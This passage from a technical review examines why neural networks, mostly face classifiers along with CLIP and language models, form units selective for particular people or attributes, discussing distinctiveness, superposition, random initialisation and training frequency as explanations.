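Wang and colleagues did relate appearance to another pattern, namely which people share a unit. Their method for FC6 was as follows, and they did the same for FC7:

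1. Record the activations of all 4,096 units for each of the 500 photographs.
2. Convert these into positions on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep photographs with similar activations close together.
3. For one unit, place its activation for each photograph at that photograph's position, and smooth the values into a continuous surface.
4. Shuffle the activations among the photographs and smooth again, 1,000 times.
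5. Find the points where the real surface is higher than the shuffled surfaces would explain (P < 0.01). A large enough patch of these points is the unit's tuning region.

The article gives the minimum patch size as 0.23 (23%) of the map. This cannot be right, because a typical region covered only 5–6% of the map. Cao and colleagues used a minimum of 2.5%.

A unit shows region-based coding if the people it encodes are neighbours on the map. This was true of 24.9% of the multiple-identity units in FC6 and 36.5% in FC7. If the 50 people were spread evenly, a typical region would contain about three of them.

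Some units would encode neighbours by chance. On an evenly filled map, each person has about six immediate neighbours, so a unit that encoded two people at random would encode neighbours about 12% of the time (6 out of 49). The observed shares are two to three times as high. The clustering also does not depend on the flat map, since Wang and colleagues found that, in the layer's full set of activations, people encoded by the same unit were closer together than other people.

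The shuffling test adds little evidence that similar people share units, because a unit that consistently responds to just one person can also produce a significant patch. That person's ten photographs lie close together on the map, and shuffling scatters their activations. The evidence for sharing comes from where the people encoded by a unit lie on the map.

### A map made from the same units

The map's layout partly follows visible attributes. One dimension separates men from women, and darker-skinned faces lie together in one corner. This suggests that units with a tuning region respond to people who look alike.

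The positions on the FC6 map come from the activations of the FC6 units. Two people are close together because many of these units respond to them similarly, so a unit that responds strongly to one is likely to respond strongly to the other. A single unit has little influence on the map because it supplies only one of 4,096 numbers, but groups of units with similar responses can have a large influence.

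An ordinary distributed code could also produce tuning regions, so region-based coding need not be a special kind of code. Each unit is one axis of the layer's full activation space, and the people it encodes are those furthest along that axis. If these people also have similar activations on other units, they will be neighbours on the map.

The circularity is more serious if distance from the average FC6 activations is used to explain why some people have more units, because a person further from the average has more units above the two-standard-deviation cut-off. Under the normal approximation, about 4.8% of units would encode someone 20% further from the average than is typical, and about 0.6% would encode someone 20% closer than is typical.

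Small differences in distance could therefore produce a range like the one on the chart's colour scale. This does not explain why some people are further from the average. Their faces might be unusual, their photographs might share unusual lighting, or the network might have learned to separate them during training.

Some evidence suggests that the map reflects what people see. Cao and colleagues asked patients and members of the public to rate the visual similarity of all 1,225 pairs of celebrities. The ratings correlated with similarity in the network, especially in its later layers. But *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), which compared networks with brain scans and people's judgements of moving faces, found a match in the intermediate layers and not in the later ones that identify individuals. FC6 and FC7 are late layers, so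 faces that are close together on their maps may not always look alike.

Most multiple-identity units (75.1% in FC6 and 63.5% in FC7) also encode people who are not neighbours. Appearance could still explain some of these. A unit that responds to glasses might encode a white man and a Black woman who are far apart on a map organised largely by gender and skin tone. Flattening 4,096 dimensions into two can also separate people who are close in the full space. Other units may encode two people who have high activations for unrelated reasons.

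People with no close neighbours on the map have nobody similar to share a unit with, so they might have more single-identity units and fewer multiple-identity units. This would fit the face-space account of distinctiveness, in which a distinctive face has few neighbours. The chart combines both kinds of unit, so it cannot be used to test this possibility.

### Neurons in the human brain

Cao and colleagues avoided part of the circularity by placing the responses of human neurons on the network's map, because the neurons had no influence on where the faces lay. They recorded the neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for treatment. In the main experiment, 12 patients looked at the 500 celebrity photographs and pressed a button whenever a photograph appeared twice in a row. The electrodes recorded 1,577 sufficiently active neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus,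 two structures involved in emotion and memory.

The criteria were similar to those for the network, but with a looser first test (P < 0.05), and 155 neurons (9.8%) met them. About 79 would pass the first test by chance, and fewer would pass both. Of the 155, 53 encoded one person and 102 encoded several, with an average of 2.5 people each. For 42 of these 102 neurons, the people were neighbours on the map of at least one of four network layers. On the FC7 map alone, this was true of 30 (29%), close to the shares for the network's own units.

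Similar-looking celebrities may also have similar careers or appear in the same films, and neurons in these areas can respond to people with such connections. Cao and colleagues compared the roles of visual similarity and association in 62 multiple-identity neurons from five patients who had rated how closely the celebrities were associated. Visual similarity alone explained which people 16 neurons encoded, association alone did so for 6, and both were relevant for 21. Neither was relevant for the remaining 19, so people may also share a neuron for reasons that these measures don't capture.

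Two further experiments used faces that the patients did not know. In the first, 26 neurons had tuning regions on the celebrity map that also contained photographs of strangers. These neurons responded slightly more strongly (by 0.18 standard deviations) to strangers inside their regions than to those outside. The second used 300 computer-generated faces, mapped by the shape and skin settings that produced them rather than by a recognition network. Of 658 neurons, 61 had a tuning region on this map. The second experiment is better evidence that neurons can respond to groups of faces with similar visible features, because its measure of similarity comes from how the images were made. Wang and colleagues did not report a comparable test on the units of VGG-16.

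Cao and colleagues also found that the network could identify only 3.8% of the celebrity photographs from their backgrounds, compared with 97.4% from cropped faces, so shared backgrounds are unlikely to explain much of the grouping. Brightness did not explain which people the 42 neurons encoded either. Average brightness was 117 for the white celebrities they encoded and 120 for the other white celebrities, and 98 and 106 for the corresponding groups of Black celebrities. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with only nine Black celebrities the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Brightness is a property of the photographs themselves, but it is a very limited measure of how distinctive a face looks.

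## How hair, glasses and skin tone enter face representations

The distinctiveness explanation links selective units to attributes such as unusual hair, glasses or an uncommon skin tone. An attribute can give a person a selective unit only if the network's activations depend on that attribute. Most research on this dependence examines the embedding, the list of top-layer activations that describes a face, rather than single units. It measures how far a change in hair or glasses moves the embedding, or how much accuracy falls when the network can't use the attribute.

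### Attributes that stay with a person

Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, examined 40 attributes, including baldness, eyeglasses and smiling, in five face-recognition models. They used about 55,000 photographs of 1,965 celebrities, each with a yes-or-no label for every attribute. For each attribute, they did the following:

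1. Select photographs that show the attribute and the same number that do not, with at most one photograph per person in each group.
2. Measure the distances between embeddings within each group and between the two groups.
3. Compare the two sets of distances using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic.

The KS statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here those of the distances between pairs of faces within a group and across groups. If 60% of the pairs within a group are closer than some distance, but only 45% of the pairs across groups are, the gap at that distance is 0.15. A value of 0 means that sharing the attribute makes no difference to how far apart two faces are.

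Most attributes had a statistically significant effect in all the models. But every KS value was well below 1, and no attribute split the faces into separate clusters as identity does.

Leroy and colleagues then asked which attributes had the largest effects. For each person, they calculated how unpredictable the attribute was across that person's photographs:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

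Here p is the share of the person's photographs that show the attribute, so H is 0 if all or none of them show it and 1 if half do. Averaged over people, H was low for baldness and for being male, and high for smiling. Its rank correlation with the KS statistic was between −0.57 and −0.66 in the five models, so attributes that vary little within a person tend to shape the embedding most. This fits Sun and colleagues' suggestion that training favours attributes that stay the same across a person's photographs.

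An attribute can also have a low average H either because it never changes within a person or because it is rare, and these two properties matter separately for distinctiveness. If only 2% of photographs show an attribute, its average H cannot exceed 0.14, even if the attribute changes often in the few people who show it. The attributes also overlap, since nearly all bald people in such a collection are men. Because the embeddings strongly separate men from women, baldness would correlate with the distances even in a network that ignored hair.

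To change one attribute at a time, Leroy and colleagues used an image generator that can, for example, lighten a synthetic person's hair while keeping the identity the same. They recorded the direction in which each embedding moved, scaled to length 1, and called this v. Their "invariance energy" compares the directions for nearby embeddings of the same person:

energy = average of (1 − v · v′)

The energy is 0 if lighter hair always moves the embedding in the same direction, and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. Changing an attribute that the network has learned to ignore should still move the embedding a little, but in haphazard directions, so high energy indicates invariance.

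They checked this on small networks that sorted points into three classes. Each point had six input values, of which only two helped tell the classes apart. Over 30 training runs, the four useless inputs had clearly higher energy than the two useful ones.

In the face-recognition models, energy was highest for image properties such as contrast and illumination, and lowest for head angle and age. AdaFace was slightly more sensitive to hair colour than ArcFace, a similar model. Glasses and skin tone were not among the eight attributes in this test.

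Leroy and colleagues also trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on 10,000 synthetic people who varied in only one attribute. The energy for an attribute rose most when that attribute varied. A network's dependence on hair colour therefore comes partly from its training photographs, and should be weaker if the people in them often change their hair colour.

### Hair

People use hair, among other features, to recognise faces. In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel build on earlier experiments in which they sorted facial features into two kinds. Changing the "critical" features (hair, lip thickness, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness) makes a face look like someone else, while changing "non-critical" ones, such as the distance between the eyes or the size of the mouth, does not.

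One study tested whether networks respond more to critical facial features than to non-critical ones, using edited photographs of 25 people and two networks with the same architecture. One network had learned to identify 1,000 people and the other to classify objects. In the face-trained network, changing critical features moved the embedding further than changing non-critical ones. The difference was smaller in the object-trained network. Both kinds of edit changed the pixels by similar amounts, so the size of the image change does not explain the result.

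The main comparison changed several features together, so it does not isolate the effect of hair. Abudarham and colleagues claim only that the information the network uses is correlated with the critical features. They explicitly do not claim that it has units tuned to lip thickness or eye shape.

They identified these features using the faces of white men, and they warn that the list may not apply to everyone. An Asian or African person's hair and eye colour stay the same across photographs, but may do little to distinguish that person from others of the same group. Whether a hair colour is distinctive therefore depends on the other people in the set.

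In *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) tested the role of hair by removing information about it during training. They trained a vision transformer on about 252,000 photographs labelled with identity and 19 attributes. They divided the attributes into five groups: the eye region, mouth, nose, hair and accessories. Each group could have its own small classifier, which predicted that group's labels from the embedding.

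They suppressed a group by reversing the training signal between its classifier and the rest of the network. The classifier still learned to predict hair, for example, but the embedding changed to make that prediction harder. They then measured how accurately the network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person.

| Training in addition to identity | Average accuracy | Accuracy on pairs of childhood photographs |
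|---|---|---|
| None | 84.13% | 79.35% |
| Predict eye region, mouth and nose | 84.66% | 80.50% |
| Predict the same three, suppress accessories | 84.74% | 80.30% |
| Predict the same three, suppress hair | 84.04% | 78.35% |

Suppressing hair lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.62 percentage points, although Dias and colleagues describe the loss as large. The loss reached 2.15 points for childhood photographs, while accuracy on one of the five benchmarks rose slightly. Suppressing accessories raised accuracy by 0.08 points. With 6,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and Dias and colleagues do not report how much results varied across seeds, so the gain for accessories is too small to interpret. The loss for hair is more convincing, but it suggests that hair makes a modest contribution that other features can mostly replace.

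The same study also tested how well hair labels alone, without photographs, can be used to identify people. A simple classifier given only the eight hair labels was 79.81% accurate at telling whether two photographs showed the same person, compared with 50% for guessing. Another classifier, which had to name the person, was right only 1.65% of the time. This is far better than the 0.02% expected by chance, which implies about 5,000 people, but eight yes-or-no labels have only 256 combinations, so a classifier given nothing else can never name more than 256 different people. Labels like these place a person in a group with similar hair, and other features are needed to tell the members of that group apart.

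The verification figures may be too high. The hat and earring labels alone gave an accuracy of 75.07%. Even if neither label ever changed for the same person, that accuracy would require half of all pairs of different people to differ in at least one of them. People put on and take off hats and earrings from day to day, so something else about the labels or the choice of pairs probably raised the accuracy.

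Dias and colleagues suspect that hair predicts identity partly because people in common data sets rarely change it. If so, hair could be a shortcut in these data sets without being a reliable sign of identity elsewhere.

### Glasses

In that study, Dias and colleagues grouped glasses with eyebrows and bags under the eyes rather than with accessories. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025) provide better evidence in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*. They used nine trained models and photographs of 1,000 people to map which parts of a photograph contribute to recognition.

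The method compares two photographs of the same person. For each position in a layer, it calculates how strongly the activation affects the similarity of the two embeddings, multiplies this by the activation, and adds up the positive results over all filters. A separate program labels each pixel as nose, hair, glasses, background and so on. The table shows what share of the highlighted pixels fell in each region.

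| Region | All highlighted pixels, range over nine models | Strongest 1% of pixels, range over nine models | Strongest 1% of pixels, range over ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 8.0–12.0% | 18.6–29.7% | 17.6–25.1% |
| Hair | 7.5–12.8% | 3.2–8.3% | 1.0–9.1% |
| Background | 7.5–12.7% | 3.8–8.4% | 1.1–12.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.9–1.2% | 0.7–1.4% | 0–15.0% |

Glasses account for about 1% of the strongest pixels on average, but most people in the photographs presumably do not wear them. The ten individuals listed in the paper differ from one another far more than the nine models do. Four had no highlighted pixels on glasses, while one had 15.0% and also the highest share for hair.

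Some of that 15.0% may be eye pixels labelled as glasses, because glasses cover the area around the eyes. The wearer's eyes accounted for 0.2% of the strongest pixels, compared with 4.4% for one of the people without glasses. Relabelled eye pixels could therefore explain about four of the 15 percentage points, leaving about 11 from the glasses or the skin visible through them.

These percentages are shares of pixels, so a large region such as hair can have a high share even if each of its pixels matters little. The maps come from layers close to the input because later layers are too coarse to locate a pair of glasses. But the highlighted pixels affect recognition. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues blacked out the most strongly highlighted 1% of pixels, the similarity between photographs of the same person fell by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random pixels.

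Glasses can also make recognition harder by hiding part of the face. In *CounterFace*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) found that coverings such as sunglasses and face masks lowered the performance of all six recognition systems they tested. Sunglasses hide the eyes, though they give the network a consistent feature if the person wears them in every photograph. If the person wears them in only a few, those photographs are harder to match with the rest.

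A feature that stands out to people may also have little or no effect on a network. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026) describes an experiment on photographs of two men with visible skin marks, Ibrahim Hassan and Lech Kaczynski. Erasing the marks barely changed the embeddings of an ArcFace model, so no unit in the embedding layer can have depended much on them. One possible reason is that the face crops were only 112 by 112 pixels, so a mark covered few of them. A small network trained only on two such men might have used the marks as shortcuts.

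### Skin tone

Skin tone is harder to study because it is correlated with other differences between demographic groups, including face shape, hair and the quality of the available photographs. Comparing Black and white faces therefore measures the effects of all these differences together.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) reduced this problem by generating synthetic faces and changing one attribute at a time. Its standard was human judgements of whether two faces looked like the same person. Three research models were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces. However, the attribute here was race, which involves more than skin tone, and dark skin is unlikely to explain the result for East Asian faces.

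Face recognition systems typically produce more false matches, in which they mistake two different people for the same person, for African Americans than for white Americans. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether skin tone explains this in two experiments, which *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews. They found no clear evidence that darker skin in itself was the cause, but the experiments do not rule out an effect. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) found that human raters do not always agree on the skin tone in a photograph, and inconsistent ratings make a real effect harder to detect.

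A network may also represent skin tone without making more errors because of it, so the experiments on false matches do not show whether the embedding depends on tone. The attribute units in DeepID2+ and the layout of Wang and colleagues' map suggest that some networks separate faces partly by tone or something correlated with it.

The higher rate of false matches among people with an uncommon skin tone is a problem for the simplest version of the distinctiveness explanation. If the skin tone set each person apart, these people should be harder to confuse with anyone else. Instead, the embeddings of different people in the group are too close together, which can happen even when a shared attribute separates the group from the majority.

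### Attribute units without identity labels

All the networks described so far in this section learned from labels for people or objects. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used a network that learned without labels. Their β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder, compresses each photograph into the activations of a small number of units and then reconstructs the photograph from them. Its training target is the photograph itself, so it has no output codes for individual people.

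For each photograph, every unit produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training adds random noise of size σ to the mean. The network minimises:

loss = reconstruction error + β × sum over units of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The second part is a penalty on information. It is zero for a unit whose output does not depend on the photograph (μ = 0 and σ = 1) and grows as the unit becomes more precise. Setting β above 1 gives this penalty more weight.

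This penalty can favour a separate unit for each property. Suppose faces vary only in hair length and smile. Hair length affects many pixels, so a good reconstruction allows noise of only 0.1 in it, while noise of 0.5 in the smile is acceptable. If the activations have an overall variance of 1, the average penalty for a unit is ln(1/σ). The two possible arrangements then cost:

- one unit for each property: ln(1/0.1) + ln(1/0.5) = 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0
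- two units that each carry an equal mixture of both: ln(1/0.1) + ln(1/0.1) = 4.6

The objective penalizes the mixture more because noise in either unit affects hair length, so both units have to be precise. If the two properties needed the same precision, mixing them would not increase the penalty. The objective therefore encourages separate units but does not guarantee them.

Parde and colleagues argue that a layer's axes can rotate without affecting the output. This argument does not apply to a β-VAE, because the noise and the penalty apply to each unit separately, so a rotation can increase the loss.

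The units in the β-VAE came to follow properties such as gender and age. An earlier version of the study, *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (2020), also mentions hair length. Higgins and colleagues found that these properties corresponded closely to the responses of single neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising faces. A later study of a similar model, *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, reports that the model's units did not seem to capture finer details, such as the size and position of the eyes or nose.

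Attribute-selective units can therefore form without identity labels, arbitrary output codes or a many-to-one task. In face classifiers, the output code may still affect which attributes get units and how many units form. A unit that follows hair length responds to everyone according to their hair and does not represent any one person, so units for individual people may still require a code.

### A unit for an attribute or for a person

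An attribute unit can look exactly like a person unit if the person has the attribute in every photograph and nobody else ever does. Suppose Anna has blue hair. The table shows how three kinds of unit would respond.

| Photograph | Unit for blue hair | Unit for Anna | Unit for Anna with blue hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna with blue hair | On | On | On |
| Anna with brown hair | Off | On | Off |
| Someone else with blue hair | On | Off | Off |
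| Someone else with brown hair | Off | Off | Off |

If Anna has blue hair in every photograph and nobody else does, the data contain only the cases in the top and bottom rows. All three units then have the same localist gap, precision and informedness. Telling them apart requires photographs, real or edited, of the two middle cases.

The studies of embeddings leave an even earlier question open, which is whether any single unit responds strongly to the attribute at all. When Anna dyes her hair, the distance that her embedding moves is:

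distance = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²)

Each Δ is the change in one unit. In a layer of 512 units, a distance of 1 could come from one unit changing by 1 or from all 512 changing by about 0.044. Distances and angles between embeddings are the same in both cases, as are the KS statistic, the invariance energy and the accuracy of matching faces by these distances.

A classifier can therefore depend strongly on hair and still use a fully distributed code, in which a person's unusual hair produces an unusual pattern of activity across many units and no unit is dedicated to that person. To connect hair to selective units, researchers would have to measure how unusual each person's hair is in the photographs and check whether people with more unusual hair have a greater number of selective units, or better ones. None of these studies made that comparison.

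## Frequency, competition and chance as further explanations

Bowers and colleagues showed with their word-list network that some classes can get localist units even when all are equally distinctive. Which classes get them may depend on competition between features for limited space, the random starting weights, or how often a class appears in the training data.

### Competition for limited space

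Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that have to store more features than they have room for. A feature here is any property of an input, such as a floppy ear in a picture of a dog. Each input is a list of feature values x, and each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of hidden dimensions, h, and then reconstructs it:

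h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss:

L = sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the researchers set by hand. The network can drop a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or let it share dimensions with other features. Sharing is what Elhage and colleagues call superposition. (It is not the same as the "superposition catastrophe".)

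The simplest case has two features, A and B, and one hidden dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. Without the bias b, the average losses are:

- keep A and drop B: I_B × p/3
- keep B and drop A: I_A × p/3
- share the dimension, with A positive and B negative: (I_A + I_B) × p²/6

Sharing works because h is positive when only A is active and negative when only B is. The ReLU removes the unwanted negative output, so the reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Errors occur only when both features are active and partly cancel, which happens with probability p². The table gives the losses when A has an importance of 1.

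| Importance of B | p | Keep A only | Keep B only | Share | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.046 | Drop B |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.083 | Share |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.667 | 0.167 | 0.458 | Drop A |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.017 | 0.005 | Share |

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity, and found abrupt changes between these outcomes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a fourth outcome that Tom McGrath calculated for the version without a bias. If both features are important and usually active, the network can give them equal weights with the same sign. The dimension then represents their sum, so its value doesn't show how much each feature contributed. For equally important features, this solution has the lowest loss when p is above 4/7.

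In a face classifier, a feature could be an attribute or a whole person. Two people never appear in the same photograph, so storing them in opposite directions does no harm, and Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to store mutually exclusive features this way. Competition therefore favours units that represent two people over units that represent only one. Such a sigmoid unit could have a high activation for Anna, a low one for Ben and an intermediate one for everyone else, which would make it localist for both.

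How often a feature is active also affects how much space it gets. In another experiment, five equally important features shared two dimensions, and each was active in 5% of inputs. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more common, the others moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it.

The competition explanation predicts that the same features will win with any random seed if features differ clearly in importance or frequency. The loss does not determine which features win when they are equal in both respects.

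But a shortage of units is a poor explanation for why most people had no selective unit in the face network of Vankov and Bowers, which had 500 hidden units for 40 people.

### When a dimension is a unit

A feature with its own dimension does not necessarily have its own unit. The rotation argument of Parde and colleagues applies to the model above, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation matrix O. Suppose A and B each have their own unit. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each feature changes both units by the same amount, so both units look mixed even though the layer stores only two features in two dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) lists such rotations as a separate cause of mixed units, so finding mixed units does not show that a layer has too few dimensions for its features.

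Applying an activation function to each hidden unit removes this freedom, because a rotation would then change the output. Elhage and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five hidden units, where each feature was 75% as important as the one before.

| How often each feature was active | Arrangement with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| At least 50% of inputs | Every unit served one feature |
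| 20–50% | The three most important features had their own units, and the next three shared two |
| 5–8% | All five units were mixed and together stored eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature activated a pair of units |

These are the best of 1,000 networks at each level, so they show which arrangement works best, not what a typical seed produces. Elhage and colleagues also warn that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task and that the network bypasses it where possible.

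Each person in the 40-person set appeared in 2.5% of the photographs. In this model, a feature that rare would not get a unit of its own. But the model had fewer units than features, whereas the face network had many more units than people.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides more direct evidence that activation functions cause features to line up with units. Bird trained autoencoders, the family of networks that includes the β-VAE, on handwritten digits and CIFAR images. He replaced the usual activation function with one that acts along a rotated set of axes. After training, the hidden activations clustered along or directly away from the rotated axes, not the standard ones.

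Bird also looked for "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to a single person or concept, by comparing how strongly different image categories aligned with individual axes he chose. One axis was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and several other categories, and he interprets it as detecting sky or water. He interprets a second axis as detecting vehicles and a third as detecting eyes, possibly including car headlights.

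These are closer to attribute units, and none is a unit for one category. They formed without class labels or arbitrary output codes. Bird calls the results preliminary. He picked the examples by hand, describes the interpretations as subjective, and found other units whose responses did not differ by category. He concludes that there is not enough evidence for a local code across the whole network.

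### Chance in the starting weights

Before training, hidden units have random weights, so some happen to respond slightly more to one feature than to others. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows how training can turn this chance difference into a lasting assignment of the unit to that feature.

Their network resembles the first model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many hidden units (m) as features (n), and only one feature is active at a time. Training also penalises the total size of the hidden activations. If Wᵢ is the list of weights between feature i and the hidden units, the loss is:

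L = sum over i of [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + sum over j ≠ i of ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

The first term is smallest when the network represents the feature at full strength. The second penalises overlap between features, and the third pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, λ. Ignoring overlap and constant factors, the size of a weight w changes at the rate:

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|w| − λ

Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink. If ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As ‖Wᵢ‖² approaches 1, the size a weight needs to avoid shrinking rises until only one weight is left. That weight usually belongs to the unit that had the largest weight at the start.

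Two features have their largest starting weight on the same unit with probability 1/m. Half the time the two weights have opposite signs, and the unit can keep both features. If the signs match, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the unit. The expected number of shared units is therefore about:

n²/(4m)

Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units, and the counts matched the formula well. The formula gives 64 shared units for the smallest layer and four for the largest, which has 16 units for every feature. A later version of the study, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, names noise in the hidden units as another possible cause of accidental sharing.

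For 40 people and 500 hidden units, the formula gives only about 0.8 shared units, so nearly everyone should have a unit of their own. The face network had such units for about six people. The penalty on activations may explain the difference, because it concentrates each feature in one unit in this model. With weaker pressure to concentrate features, perhaps only people whose best unit started with a large lead would end up with a localist unit. Nobody has tested this. Lecomte and colleagues note that the penalty is uncommon in practice and suggest studying whether activation functions can have a similar effect.

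The assumption that only one feature is active at a time fits people better than attributes, since a face belongs to one person but can have both glasses and a beard. One reader of the report predicted that accidental sharing would become much rarer if features often occurred together. The authors replied that unrelated features seldom occur together, but agreed that the effect needed testing.

All features in this model are interchangeable, so a new seed changes which ones share units, and over many seeds no feature is favoured. If chance alone gave units to six of 40 people in each run, two runs would have an average of 6 × 6/40 = 0.9 people with units in common. If looks or frequency alone determined who got a unit, the same six people would get one every time. Real networks could fall in between. A person whose photographs differ strongly from the rest may produce larger differences in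 activation even before training, which would improve that person's chances of getting a unit without guaranteeing one.

The wide variation between runs in Gale and colleagues' artificial classes suggests that chance affects at least the number of localist units.

### Frequency and the person neurons of CLIP

Everyone in the 40-person set had ten photographs, so frequency cannot explain who was favoured there. In photographs collected from the internet, however, some people appear far more often than others.

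CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match such images with their captions. It has no fixed list of people to identify. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found hidden units in CLIP that respond to particular people and characters. One responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to Mike Pence. They found no unit specifically for Jennifer Aniston, but one for the television series "Friends" responds to her.

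These units respond to photographs, drawings and images of written names. OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a Spider-Man unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character.

A written name has no hair, glasses or skin tone, so a unit that responds to it cannot be detecting only one of those attributes. The captions are a likely explanation, because a photograph of Trump, a cartoon of him and a sign with his name on it look very different but probably all have captions that mention him. This resembles the many-to-one task of Vankov and Bowers. However, the response to a name shows only what the unit does after training, and Trump's hair could still have helped the unit to form early in training.

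Goh and colleagues say that which people get units is partly random, but seems to depend on how prevalent they are in the training data and how strongly others react to them. Trump was the only person for whom they found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. This fits a combination of frequency and chance, in which the people who appear most often get a unit with almost any random seed, while whether somewhat less common people get one depends on chance.

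Competition could explain why frequency would matter. The loss is a sum over training examples, so a poor representation of a common person adds more to it than a poor representation of a rare one. In the one-dimensional model above, two people can share the dimension without raising the loss, but there is no room for a third. If the three are equally important, the loss is lowest when the network leaves out the person with the fewest photographs.

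The evidence from CLIP is only an impression of a correlation. Researchers are more likely to recognise a unit for Donald Trump than one for someone they have never heard of, which would make famous people seem favoured even if they were not. Famous people also appear in more varied settings and provoke stronger reactions, and these differences may matter rather than the number of images. To test the effect of frequency, researchers would need to change how often the same people appear in training while keeping the variety of their photographs the same.

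Nor does a person need to appear in the training data at all, as the DeepID2+ units that responded to George Bush showed.

### Units that recur across models

If chance alone determined what each unit responds to, separately trained networks would have few units in common. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid and colleagues measured how many they share. They call the shared units "Rosetta neurons" and find them as follows:

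1. Give two independently trained models the same inputs.
2. Calculate the correlation between the activations of every hidden unit in one model and every hidden unit in the other.
3. Keep the pairs in which each unit is the other's closest match.

For images, they compared recognition models, including open versions of CLIP, with image generators. For text, they compared four families of language models. In both cases, larger models had more recurring units, but a model with ten times as many hidden units had only about three to five times as many recurring ones. The number of recurring units was proportional to the total number of hidden units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. Untrained networks had very few recurring units, and the number did not rise consistently with size.

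The recurring units also became more selective as models grew. In the larger open CLIP models, a language model judged that a larger share of the recurring units, and a smaller share of the others, responded to a single visual feature. In language models, the output weights of recurring units became more concentrated on a few words as size increased, but those of the other units did not. Larger networks thus have a greater number of selective units and also more units that respond to a mix of features.

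Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of competition. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1. Importance reflects how common a feature is and how much it helps with the task. The network has a limited budget for isolating features in single units, and the best way to spend it gives each feature an isolation of:

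s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

Features ranked below the cut-off r₀ in importance have no isolation. If r₀ is 100 and β is 2, the tenth feature has an isolation of 99, the fiftieth has 3 and the hundredth has 0. r₀ grows in proportion to the number of hidden units raised to the power 1/β, so with β = 2, doubling r₀ takes four times as many units.

In this model, larger networks also have clean units for rarer features. The Pythia language models fit this prediction, because the strongest responses of their recurring units shifted towards specialised text, such as code and mathematics, as model size increased. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so greater exposure to code cannot explain the shift.

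Unlike AlexNet's monarch units, one recurring unit in a Pythia model picked out nearly all members of its class, JavaScript functions, with few false alarms. Dravid and colleagues ranked functions written in several programming languages by how strongly they activated this unit, then selected about as many of the top functions as there were JavaScript functions. The selection's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a non-recurring unit that also responded to JavaScript. The recurring unit was, however, an example chosen for its selectivity.

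These results are strong evidence that training data and tasks influence which selective units form, since the models differed in their starting weights and often in their design. They do not rule out chance as an explanation for the remaining units. Recurring units may also look more selective partly because a unit that follows one clear feature is easier for researchers to match than one that mixes many. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features influence which ones share space, so even a mixed unit might recur.

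Dravid and colleagues did not test whether units for particular people recur. If their model applies to people, someone who appears often in the photographs should have a recurring unit in both small and large networks, while someone who appears less often should have one only in large enough networks. Which people have recurring units would then depend on the size of the network as well as on the photographs.

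## How to separate the explanations by experiment

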